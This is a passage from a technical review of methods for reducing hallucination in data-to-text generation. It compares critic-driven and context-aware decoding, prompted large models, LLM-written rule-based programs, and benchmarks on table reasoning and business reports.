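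Google, by contrast, is adding support for fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announce that supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026. The November entries introducing three newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, list many features but not tuning. Customers who want to fine-tune may therefore have to use an older model than the best one available.

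In a post on Google's developer forum titled *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer described a production service that ran on fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on June 17, 2026. At the time of the post, customers could not fine-tune any Gemini 3 model, so there was nothing to move the training to. General availability for Gemini 3.8 Flash came five months after the planned shutdown.

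A team can avoid this dependence by downloading a model with open weights, such as Llama 3.1, and running it on owned or rented machines. The team can then use every method in the cost table and keep the resulting model for as long as it likes. But it has to maintain the system itself, and may still want to replace the model when a better one appears.

Some of the work can be reused when a model is replaced. An adapter fits the matrices of one particular model, and a confidence score or an extra branch depends on one network's internal states, so these usually have to be remade. Cleaned references, noise labels and human-checked test cases are separate from the model, and a team can use them with the next one. They are also the most expensive items to produce, so a second retraining, if it is still allowed, costs much less than the first.

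## Can a checker at decoding time replace retraining?

A checker can make a small model noticeably more faithful without changing its weights, but the same kind of checker had almost no effect on larger models already fine-tuned for data-to-text. The best-tested methods are critic-driven decoding, which trains a separate classifier to check candidate words against the data, and context-aware decoding, which needs no training and compares the model's predictions with and without the input.

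### How a critic changes the next word

Lango and Dušek add a condition to the usual next-token probability. Let x be the data, yₜ a candidate for the next token, and c the event that the text matches the data. By Bayes' rule,

P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, c) = P(c | y₁…yₜ, x) × P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) / P(c | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x)

The model already computes P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x). The critic supplies P(c | y₁…yₜ, x), its estimate of the probability that the text still matches the data after the candidate is added. The denominator depends only on words already written, so it is the same for every candidate and can be ignored. That leaves the product of these two probabilities, which come from separately trained networks.

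In practice the method adds logarithms and gives the critic a weight λ:

score = ln P(model) + λ × ln P(critic)

Suppose the model gives a wrong country a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.3, while the critic gives them 0.05 and 0.9. With λ = 0.25, the scores are

wrong country: ln 0.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.05 = −0.69 − 0.75 = −1.44

right country: ln 0.3 + 0.25 × ln 0.9 = −1.20 − 0.03 = −1.23

The right country now has the higher score, so the model writes it.

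To save time, the critic scores only the model's five most likely tokens. Raising the number to 15 made little difference. The critic is unreliable after only a word or two, so its weight rises from λ/5 at the first token to λ at the fifth. This warm-up improved the scores of nearly every version, but it weakens the check at the start of a sentence. At the third token the weight is 0.15, and the model would still choose the wrong country, which scores −1.14 against −1.22 for the right one.

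### Inventing mistakes for the critic to learn from

The critic is a pretrained encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-base, with a small classifier on top. It reads the data followed by the text so far. Every prefix of a reference text, from the first word to the whole text, is an example of text that matches the data. Lango and Dušek tried five ways of automatically making the examples the critic also needs of text that does not match.

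One WebNLG input describes a ship, the A-Rosa Luna, with a length of 125,800 millimetres and an engine from MTU Friedrichshafen. The reference text names the engine first and then gives the length as 125.8 metres. The table shows a mismatching text of each kind for this ship, and the results of using each critic with BART-base, a small encoder-decoder fine-tuned on WebNLG.

| Source of the mismatching text | Example | NLI score | Major hallucinations (%) | Omissions (%) |
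|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 0.841 | 40 | 25 |
| Random last word | "The A-Rosa operated" | 0.855 | 30 | 20 |
| Random word or sentence, with the text continuing after it | "The A-Rosa operated is" | 0.868 | 29 | 27 |
| Likely next word from a model that does not see the data | "The A-Rosa Luna powers" | 0.859 | 29 | 23 |
| Likely next word from the fine-tuned model | "The A-Rosa Luna is supplied" | 0.834 | 37 | 26 |
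| The fine-tuned model's own sentence | "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long" | 0.839 | 37 | 26 |

The two critics trained on the model's own output barely helped, and the last example suggests why. The text is correct about the ship's length, 125.8 metres, but it counts as a mistake because the reference mentions the engine first. A critic that learns from such examples is partly learning to punish rewording.

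The percentages come from five experts who read the outputs for 100 inputs. With so few inputs, a drop of ten or eleven texts with major hallucinations could be partly luck, but the rise in NLI score from 0.841 to 0.868 was statistically significant. The benefit was larger for inputs with more facts. With the simplest critic, trained on random last words, the share of texts with major hallucinations fell by 10 percentage points overall, by 15.3 for inputs with at least three facts and by 20 for inputs with at least five. The critic with the best NLI score helped more on subjects missing from the training data (0.783 to 0.820) than on familiar ones (0.889 to 0.909). It also worked with beam search, which tracks several partial sentences at once instead of one, raising the score from 0.852 to 0.898.

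Without beam search, BLEU stayed within about half a point of the original score with the critics, and the experts found fewer disfluent texts with four of the five. With beam search, the critic with the best NLI score lowered BLEU from 47.57 to 46.06. Even with the best critics, the experts still found a major hallucination in nearly three in ten texts.

The critic that worked best on WebNLG was not the best on a second dataset, OpenDialKG, which pairs facts with lines of dialogue. The simplest critic did best there, raising the NLI score from 0.748 to 0.796 while BLEU fell from 11.74 to 9.67. The best critic from WebNLG raised the NLI score only to 0.754, and the other three lowered it. Accuracy on the invented mistakes didn't predict which critic would work best either, since all five classified at least 92% of their validation examples correctly. A team would have to train several critics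 and test each one during decoding.

### What a critic cannot repair

The critic learns from the references which text matches the data, so it also learns their errors. Training it on WikiBio would mean using "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british" as an example of matching text. Lango and Dušek acknowledge that noisy training data may make the critic less effective. The method is therefore best suited to fairly clean datasets, where divergence is not the main cause of hallucination.

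Checking also slows generation. For each new token, the critic runs on the data and the text five times, once per candidate, so a 25-token sentence takes 125 runs.

A critic can only rerank the tokens the model proposes. After "kian emadi (born", the five most likely tokens might all begin dates. If the critic gives each one 0.05, all five scores fall by 0.75, and the model writes the same date it would have written without the critic. Leaving out the bracket would have been better, but greedy decoding picks one token at a time and cannot go back to remove it.

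Finally, the decoder must read and change token probabilities at every step, which rules out many hosted models. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, could not run similar decoders on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because the interface does not expose the necessary scores. The critic also works only on text generated from left to right, so it would have no finished beginning to evaluate in the diffusion models that Merimi and colleagues tested.

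*PrefixNLI* (2025) is a close successor to the critic. Its checker is an entailment model specialized in judging unfinished text. The experiments, on news summaries, compare it with a slower method that completes the summary before scoring a candidate. They don't show how such a model would handle a list of facts.

### Contrasting predictions with and without the input

Context-aware decoding needs no critic. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the same model twice at each step, once with the source text and once without it, and favour words that the source makes more likely. If s₁ is a word's raw score with the source and s₀ its score without, the new score is

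(1 + α) × s₁ − α × s₀

After normalization, this is the same as multiplying the word's usual probability by a ratio:

P(word | source, text so far) × [P(word | source, text so far) / P(word | text so far)]^α

Their example is a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina has won, the language model LLaMA still answers "Two", which was true when its training data were written. Suppose "Two" has a probability of 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it, and "Three" has 0.4 and 0.1. With α = 0.5,

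Two: 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.8)^0.5 ≈ 0.40

Three: 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1)^0.5 = 0.80

so "Three" wins. Filippova's language-model noise score compares the same two kinds of prediction, but uses the comparison to label references before training.

The gains were large for models that had only been pretrained and much smaller for FLAN-T5, which had already been fine-tuned on many tasks. FactKB, in the table, is an automatic measure of factual consistency. NQ is a set of questions with supporting documents, and NQ-Swap replaces the answer in each document with a different name, so a model can answer correctly only by following the document.

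| Model | Decoding | News summaries, CNN/DM (FactKB) | News summaries, XSum (FactKB) | NQ (% correct) | NQ-Swap (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 30 billion | Ordinary | 76.8 | 47.7 | 23.8 | 9.6 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | Context-aware | 87.8 | 66.4 | 34.0 | 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | Ordinary | 90.4 | 29.8 | 85.5 | 73.0 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | Context-aware | 93.1 | 35.0 | 82.5 | 77.1 |

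The method reduces performance only on NQ, which was part of FLAN-T5's training data. Shi and colleagues think this explains the drop. If so, the method helps least when a model has already learned the task, as is usual in data-to-text.

### The 2025 retest on data-to-text

Duong and colleagues tested both methods in that situation, as baselines for their own training method, SCOPE. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on four data-to-text datasets and then changed only the decoding. They also tested PMI decoding, a relative of context-aware decoding that applies only when the next token is uncertain. The table gives NLI scores out of 100.

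| Model | Dataset | Ordinary decoding | Critic | Context-aware | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | ToTTo | 46.42 | 46.22 | 46.33 | 46.36 |
| | E2E | 92.62 | 92.70 | 92.74 | 92.66 |
| | FeTaQA | 39.06 | 39.10 | 39.67 | 39.23 |
| | WebNLG | 79.36 | 79.47 | 79.62 | 79.54 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | ToTTo | 46.56 | 46.59 | 46.68 | 46.55 |
| | E2E | 93.39 | 93.58 | 93.25 | 93.43 |
| | FeTaQA | 39.66 | 39.82 | 39.56 | 40.03 |
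| | WebNLG | 80.07 | 80.24 | 82.55 | 80.02 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | ToTTo | 46.70 | 46.72 | 46.40 | 46.48 |
| | E2E | 92.64 | 92.80 | 92.28 | 92.80 |
| | FeTaQA | 39.90 | 39.55 | 39.99 | 39.80 |
| | WebNLG | 84.71 | 84.62 | 85.26 | 84.86 |

Only one of the 36 changes exceeds one point. Context-aware decoding gained 2.48 points on WebNLG with the larger Llama 2, but the paper does not mark this gain as statistically significant. The critic's largest gain is 0.19 points. On ToTTo, SCOPE raised the same scores by 5 to 8 points.

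GPT-4 compared texts the smaller Llama 2 generated using each method with texts from ordinary decoding. GPT-4 rated between 82% and 99% of the pairs as ties. On ToTTo, it rated the text generated with the critic as better in 4.4% of the comparisons and worse in 4.1%.

So little changed because the methods were run at very low settings. Duong and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best NLI score, starting from the ranges in the original papers. For data-to-text, the search chose critic weights between 0.01 and 0.10, where Lango and Dušek had used 0.25 on WebNLG. For context-aware decoding, it chose values of α between 0.01 and 0.09, where Shi and colleagues recommend 0.5. At these settings the methods have almost no effect. With a critic weight of 0.10, the wrong country in the earlier example would win by −0.99 to −1.21, and with α at 0.09 LLaMA would still answer "Two". The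 retest suggests that stronger settings changed the text without making it more faithful. It does not show that the methods leave the text unchanged at their usual strength.

A weak critic probably doesn't explain the poor result. Duong and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-large, a larger classifier than the original, and trained it on the kind of mistakes that had worked best on WebNLG.

#### Why the gains disappeared

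Duong and colleagues suggest that the critic and PMI decoding may suit the smaller encoder-decoders they were designed for. They also suggest that context-aware and PMI decoding were designed mainly for summarization.

Their summarization results fit both suggestions. On PubMed, where the task is to summarize medical articles' conclusions, context-aware decoding raised the smaller Llama 2's AlignScore from 46.9 to 52.7, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries in 53.8% of cases and the ordinary ones in 34.3%. The critic raised AlignScore only to 48.0, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries about as often as the ordinary ones (38.8% against 39.1%). A large fine-tuned model can therefore benefit from context-aware decoding, so model size alone does not explain why the method fails on tables. The critic did poorly on both kinds of task, as one would expect if the model were the problem.

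A fine-tuned large model may also have stopped making the crude mistakes that the critic can catch, such as a random word in the middle of a sentence. The critic's training contains few examples of subtler errors, such as replacing "76th governor" with "77th governor".

The formula for context-aware decoding suggests a reason. Suppose the model that wrote "american criminal defense attorney" about a man whose table lists no profession gives "attorney" a probability of 0.8 after "criminal defense", whether or not it sees the table. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, and no value of α lowers the word's score. Another word can overtake it only if the table makes that word more likely. The ratio also can't distinguish which number belongs to which team, because a box score with 24% for the Lakers and 30% for the Jazz makes both figures more likely than they would be without it.

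#### A comparison on lists of claims

In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) compare context-aware decoding with further training, starting in both cases from Llama 3.1 8B without task-specific fine-tuning. Their inputs are lists of short factual statements, which are closer to WebNLG's facts than a news article is. The further training was fine-tuning followed by preference tuning on pairs of texts written from different sets of claims.

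| Task | Measure | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous questions) | Expected answers found (%) | 52.5 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| People born in a given place | Correct claims (%) | 65.9 | 63.6 | 86.0 |
| QAMParI (questions with many answers) | F-score | 13.5 | 17.5 | 22.6 |

Context-aware decoding helped on two of the three tasks, and its drop on the third, the birthplace task, is within the margin of error. Training did better on all three. These scores measure whether the answers are right, not whether every statement follows from the input, but they suggest that context-aware decoding can recover part of the benefit of training in a model that has not yet had it.

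### Do newer decoding methods handle tables better?

Most recent work tries to stop contrastive decoding from introducing errors. Tao and Agrawal give the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered "Michael Gambon" both with and without a passage naming him, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris". If the predictions with and without the passage are nearly the same and the model is confident without it, their decoder uses the prediction made without the passage. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the passage, it decodes normally. It applies the contrast only in the remaining cases, which they found were rare. *Accept or Repair* (2026) similarly keeps initial answers that the passage supports and uses contrast to repair the others.

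This caution makes sense for question answering, where a model's own knowledge is often right. In data-to-text, it could let through the words we want to stop. For example, Tao and Agrawal's rule would accept "attorney" because the word is equally likely with and without the table and the model is confident of it.

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the source. The simplest version uses a fixed bonus and needs almost no extra computation. Other versions scale the bonus by how much the source changes the model's prediction, or by how much attention each source word receives. On XSum, scaling by the change in prediction gave Llama 3 a FactKB score of 66.9, against 45.8 for context-aware decoding. Human raters also found the attention-based version more faithful than context-aware decoding on a mixture of summaries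 and answers (4.31 against 3.82 out of 5). But on NQ-Swap, where the source contradicts what the model has learned, context-aware decoding got 58.5% of answers right with Llama 3, while the boosting versions got at most 34.9%.

A bonus for source words would probably favour "rider" over "attorney" when the table contains "rider". This is roughly what a copy mechanism does, and it has the same weakness. The fixed bonus is identical for the Lakers' 24% and the Jazz's 30%, so it would not help the model choose the right team's figure.

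Favouring the source can also make the prose worse. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, found that context-aware decoding made a Llama 2 chat model's replies more faithful to supplied knowledge than greedy decoding did. But it also cut their creativity score from 30.0 to 21.7 and their coherence from 57.3 to 52.8. Context-aware decoding subtracts the predictions the model makes without the knowledge, whereas their method mixes them in and then favours candidates that resemble the supplied text. It matched or slightly exceeded context-aware decoding on faithfulness and kept creativity at 29.9. That creativity may be useful in product descriptions, but it matters little in weather reports.

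*Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) uses neither a critic nor a contrast to score each candidate token, but combines the token's probability with the similarity between its internal vector and the average vector of the text accepted so far. It then scores longer segments, partly by their similarity to the input, and rewrites or discards the weak ones. With Llama 3.1, this raised the average F-score for word overlap with the expected answers from 28.3 to 51.0 across seven datasets, although such overlap is not the same as faithfulness. In data-to-text, the token score could also favour unsupported words, since "attorney" should look very similar to a text that already says "criminal defense", whether or not the input mentions an attorney.

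The published gains from these methods come mainly from articles, passages and conversations, so there is no good evidence yet that they would do better than the critic on tables. Work on detecting hallucinations gives some reason for doubt. RAGTruth, the collection of model outputs with errors marked by people, includes descriptions of businesses generated from structured Yelp data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) notes that hallucinations are markedly more common in those descriptions than in the collection's summaries and answers. Yet *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) leaves the descriptions out because their input differs from natural text.

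The detector in *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) improved less on data-to-text examples than on the other tasks. It caught most hallucinations but raised many false alarms, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of splitting up formatted data and to having few such examples in training. False alarms matter more during decoding than afterwards. A reviewer can dismiss a wrong flag on a finished text, but a decoder that acts on one steers the model away from a fact the table supports, so the text will probably omit that fact.

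## Do prompted models and generated programs make these changes unnecessary?

Prompted models and generated programs mostly make these changes unnecessary for short lists of clearly stated facts. With prompting alone, large models now describe such input with very few errors, and a human check of 100 texts produced by a program that language models wrote found no invented facts. Prompted models still make many false statements about long inputs and about tables whose numbers have to be compared or added up. But the experiments with control tags and multi-branch decoders did not cover such inputs, so changing the model has not been shown to fix these errors.

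### Prompting a model with a few facts

Early results from prompted models were poor. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) collected fresh records from public data services and asked three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, to describe them. The texts were fluent, but more than 80% contained at least one semantic error, according to both human annotators and a metric based on GPT-4.

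Newer models do far better, though on simpler input. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on sets of one to nine triples about Czech and Slovak subjects. The prompt told the models to express every fact, add nothing, and keep all numbers and dates exactly as given. Each model wrote 11,388 texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany.

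Another language model, Kimi K3, rated each text's faithfulness from 1 to 5, taking off points for omissions and unsupported claims. The two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, averaged 4.90 and 4.96. Since the ratings are whole numbers, an average of 4.96 means that at most 4% of the texts scored below 5. The table gives the averages by model size. "Same language" means Czech text about Czech facts or Slovak text about Slovak facts, and "neighbouring language" means Czech text about Slovak facts or Slovak text about Czech facts.

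| Models | English | Same language | Neighbouring language | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Four medium | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
| Three small | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |

The 1.43 mostly reflects a failure to write Upper Sorbian rather than a collapse in faithfulness. The judge had to give a 1 to any text that was in the wrong language or merely copied the triples. Across all nine models, it found one of these faults in 36.2% of the Upper Sorbian texts. It found unsupported information in only 1.5% of them, compared with 3.1% of the English texts.

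A team can get these results without the very largest models. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, averaged 4.94. It takes up 62 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator.

### When the input contradicts what the model has memorized

A prompted model might also "correct" data that conflicts with what it learned in training. To test this, Kochelka and colleagues made two altered versions of their inputs. They replaced names, places and dates with others of the same type in the counterfactual version, and with invented ones in the fictional version.

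When one counterfactual input gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, despite the instruction to keep dates as given. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born.

Such corrections had little effect on the averages. On matched inputs, faithfulness averaged 4.49 for factual triples, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. When Kochelka and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative, however implausible, the overall average fell by only 0.012.

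The apparent size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Kimi K3 rated the counterfactual texts 0.049 points lower than the factual ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same texts 0.177 points lower. Kimi's ratings are more believable because they matched a human annotator's on 71.3% of 108 texts not used to tune the judging prompt, compared with 48.1% for DeepSeek's.

Even the smaller figure may be too high. On the texts that people also rated, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points when the input was factual, but by only 0.16 when it was counterfactual. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the gap it would have to explain, so Kimi's scoring as the judge could account for the whole effect.

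This reassuring result calls for caution because a model can only contradict the input on matters it has learned something about, and Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts that models were less likely to have learned. When the models sorted the inputs into factual, counterfactual and fictional, the best got 54.2% right, compared with about a third for guessing, so many inputs probably didn't conflict with anything the models had learned. However, the large models did almost as well on inputs they had themselves classed as counterfactual (4.92) as on those they had classed as factual (4.94).

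### Having language models write the program

Rule-based generators fell out of favour because somebody had to write the rules. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, gave that work to language models. Their method starts from a collection of triples and uses no human-written texts, so there are no divergent references for it to imitate. Five agents, each with its own instructions, share the work:

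| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Test engineer | Makes up sets of triples as unit tests, with at least three tests for every relation in the data |
| Software architect | Lists the functions the program needs and what each should do |
| Software engineer | Writes the functions one at a time |
| Evaluator | Runs the program on the tests and asks a language model whether each text is correct |
| Code analyst | Works out why tests failed and decides what to redo |

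The evaluator stops a round after five failed tests. If the analyst attributes the failures to particular functions, the engineer rewrites only those. If it attributes them to the overall design, the architect produces a new one and the engineer starts again. The loop ends when the program passes every test or after a maximum of 10 rounds for GPT-4.1 and 25 for the open models. Lango and Dušek ran the whole process three times and kept the program that passed the most tests.

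The result is a single Python file that runs without any language model. These files average 168 lines, and WebNLG needed 16 of them, one for each topic. A typical program groups the triples by subject, turns each group into a clause and builds sentences from the clauses.

Such a program seldom invents facts because it runs only the code for the relations in its input. Suppose the only triple is (John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio). The code for birthPlace puts the two names on either side of a phrase such as "was born in". The code for birth dates never runs, so no date can appear, even though biographies often begin with one. The program can still be wrong if the engineer misunderstood what a relation means, and Lango and Dušek warn that it needs thorough testing before use.

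Six experts read the texts that the program written by GPT-4.1 and two neural models produced for 100 WebNLG inputs. A minor hallucination is something like a misspelled name, and a major one is a fact the data do not support.

| Texts with the fault (%) | BART, fine-tuned | Llama 3.3, prompted | Generated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Minor hallucinations | 22 | 7 | 0 |
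| Omissions | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| Disfluent wording | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| Repetition | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The program had major hallucinations in only five fewer texts than prompted Llama, a difference that could be due to chance, although it also had fewer minor ones. Its lead over BART is far too large to be chance, but BART is a weak baseline, a small model with ordinary fine-tuning and none of the training methods meant to make it faithful. In the earlier decoding experiment, even with the best critics, BART still had major hallucinations in 29% of its texts.

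The program is also fast. It generated the WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on a CPU. BART took 249 seconds on a GPU and 1,910 seconds on the same CPU, and prompted Llama took 6,360 seconds on the GPU.

People can also repair a generated program directly. Two programmers looked at 25 texts, each with one word highlighted, and always found the line of code that produced that word, taking 9.6 seconds on average. They also fixed every omission the experts had found, almost always within five minutes each. Correcting one wrong sentence from a neural model would normally require retraining the model.

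An earlier version of the idea did use reference texts, and it was less faithful. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) showed Llama 3 a set of triples with its reference and asked for a rule that would produce that text. They kept the rule if its output was within five character edits of the reference. This gave 3,408 rules, and about 110,000 more came from examples the language model made up.

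Annotators found major hallucinations in 13% of 75 texts from this system, compared with 33% for fine-tuned BART and 7% for prompted Llama 3. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some of the made-up references contained hallucinations, which the rules then reproduced. The acceptance test could not have caught these errors because it compared the output only with the reference.

### What fixed rules give up

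A generated program works only on data with the relations it was written for. If a database gains a new kind of fact, somebody has to extend the code by hand or run the agents again. Changes in format can also break the program. The programs ran without errors on WebNLG, but some failed on test sets from the 2024 GEM shared task, a public competition, because the dates in those sets were in a different format.

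The GPT-4.1 program's texts also scored lower for grammar on unusual data. Llama 3.3, acting as judge, rated 73.4% of them as grammatical on ordinary WebNLG data, but only 51.7% on GEM's counterfactual data. For the texts Llama wrote itself when prompted, the figures were 75.2% and 81.8%. Some of the program's drop may have come from the judge marking down absurd content, because a template has much the same grammar whichever names fill it.

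The program does have an advantage on counterfactual data because it has no memorized facts to draw on. According to the same judge, unsupported additions in prompted Llama's texts rose from 2.7% on the factual GEM data to 20.9% on the counterfactual version, while the program's rose from 3.4% to 6.9%. The program's rise must have a cause other than recall, such as awkward sentences or mistakes by the judge. Those causes could also explain part of Llama's rise, but probably not most of it. The effect is much larger than the one Kochelka and colleagues found, perhaps because Llama 3.3 is older and DBpedia's facts are better known.

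Quality also depends on which model writes the program. On OpenDialKG, which pairs facts with lines of dialogue, the judge found unsupported additions in 1.3% of texts from GPT-4.1's program and 5.6% of texts from Llama 3.3's. Prompting Llama 3.3 to write the text directly gave 3.0%, so with the weaker model, using a program made the output less faithful. Lango and Dušek also used Llama 3.3 as the evaluator while building all the programs, so its later judgements may be somewhat biased towards them.

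In human ratings from the shared task, a hand-written system also gave up style for accuracy. For *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers rated English texts from seven systems on a scale from 1 to 7. On DBpedia triples, the purely rule-based entry got 5.72 for leaving nothing out, just behind the best score of 5.75, and 5.47 for adding nothing, against a best of 5.62. It came last for grammar, with 4.69 against 6.21, and last for fluency. On newly collected Wikidata triples, its score for adding nothing fell to 5.00, while the best system, which combined rules with a prompted language model, got 5.81.

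### Longer inputs

WebNLG inputs have at most seven triples, and the task is to restate all of them. Real reports usually start from much more data, and the writer has to choose what matters, compare figures and work out totals. The good results on triples are little indication of how well a system can do these things.

Input length alone seems manageable. Osuji, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences*, collected sets of 8 to 69 triples about people and cities. Scores for the strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell only moderately as the inputs grew. These models were better at including every fact than at avoiding unsupported additions, and a rule-based system matched or beat them at avoiding such additions.

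The length of the texts fits this finding. In English, Claude's texts averaged 315 words and GPT-4.1's 279, while human texts describing the same facts averaged 191 and the rule-based system's 185. The scores are weaker evidence because they come from two language models, one of which was Claude rating its own texts, and cover only 21 inputs per system. The sample is small because each of the human texts, in English and Irish, took more than an hour to write.

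### Tables that need reasoning

Prompted models do much worse when they have to draw conclusions from a table. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) collected Wikipedia tables that appeared after the models' training data ended and asked the models for single-sentence insights, such as which team scored most. Crowd workers checked 250 sentences from each of four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They marked between 30% and 38% of the sentences about a set of tables balanced across subjects as incorrect or misleading.

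According to one sentence, Myanmar had the second-highest number of missing people after an earthquake, "equal to the total across all countries affected". According to another, the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only the awards for *Bird*. The words and numbers in such sentences can all come from the table, so a copy mechanism would not prevent these errors.

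Unfamiliar data did not cause the errors. Error rates were higher on an older benchmark that the models could have seen in training (35% to 43%) than on new tables covering the same mix of subjects (24% to 36%). Onderková and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the models making simpler, safer claims about the new tables.

Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, separated the use of outside information from false reasoning. They asked four models for statements with words such as "all", "most" and "no" about synthetic tables of 15 rows. For example, "Most people over 70 are retired" is true only if more than half of the rows for people over 70 list them as retired. For each statement, the model also wrote a Python function to check it, without seeing the table's values. People then checked the statements for 30 tables per model.

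| Model | Uses only the table's content (%) | True, according to the code (%) | True, according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100 | 48.7 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 99.9 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5 | 93.8 | 96.5 |

The smallest model never added information from outside the table, yet nearly half of its statements were false. Control tags address a different problem, since a tag for low noise mainly discourages words with no source in the input. The improvement from one model to the next is large and came without any training on the task.

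The checking code agreed with people on 91.2% of the statements overall and 97.5% of those from gpt-oss-120b. Of its 211 mistakes, 172 were false alarms. Some came from treating "most" as if it meant "all". A program can therefore help even when a neural model writes the text, if the model writing the program is good enough.

### Reports from business data

*T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing professional work. It tested 25 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on writing full reports from 457 real tables in fields such as finance, manufacturing and health care. Three code-writing models recalculated each figure from the table, and a result counted only if at least two agreed. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 53.5% of its numbers right overall and 74.6% when the input was a single table.

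On the largest tables, no model got more than 30% right. This reflects the set-up more than the models' faithfulness, because those tables average nearly 12 million cells and the researchers cut off whatever did not fit into the model's input. A model that has seen only part of a column cannot report the column's total, however it was trained. People can do the task, however. On 50 of the questions, human raters scored human-written reports 96.5 overall, compared with 65.6 for DeepSeek-R1's.

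Newer models did not clearly improve on this in a similar test. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Table-to-Multimodal Report Generation* (2026) gives numerical scores of 53.1 for GPT-5, 54.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 52.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, slightly below the 55.8 for the older GPT-4o. The best existing system, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that could use code, scored 59.4. Stronger models have come out since, so the best systems at the end of 2026 would probably score higher.

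The paper's own method keeps the language model and adds a search over possible reports, using database queries to check the figures along the way. In a sample of 200 of its reports, false numbers made up 24.6% of the main errors, compared with 38.5% for DeepSeek-R1. A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer false numbers, but the queries would be expected to reduce them. A query can add up a column of any length exactly, while a language model working only from the text of the table has to estimate the total or calculate it token by token.
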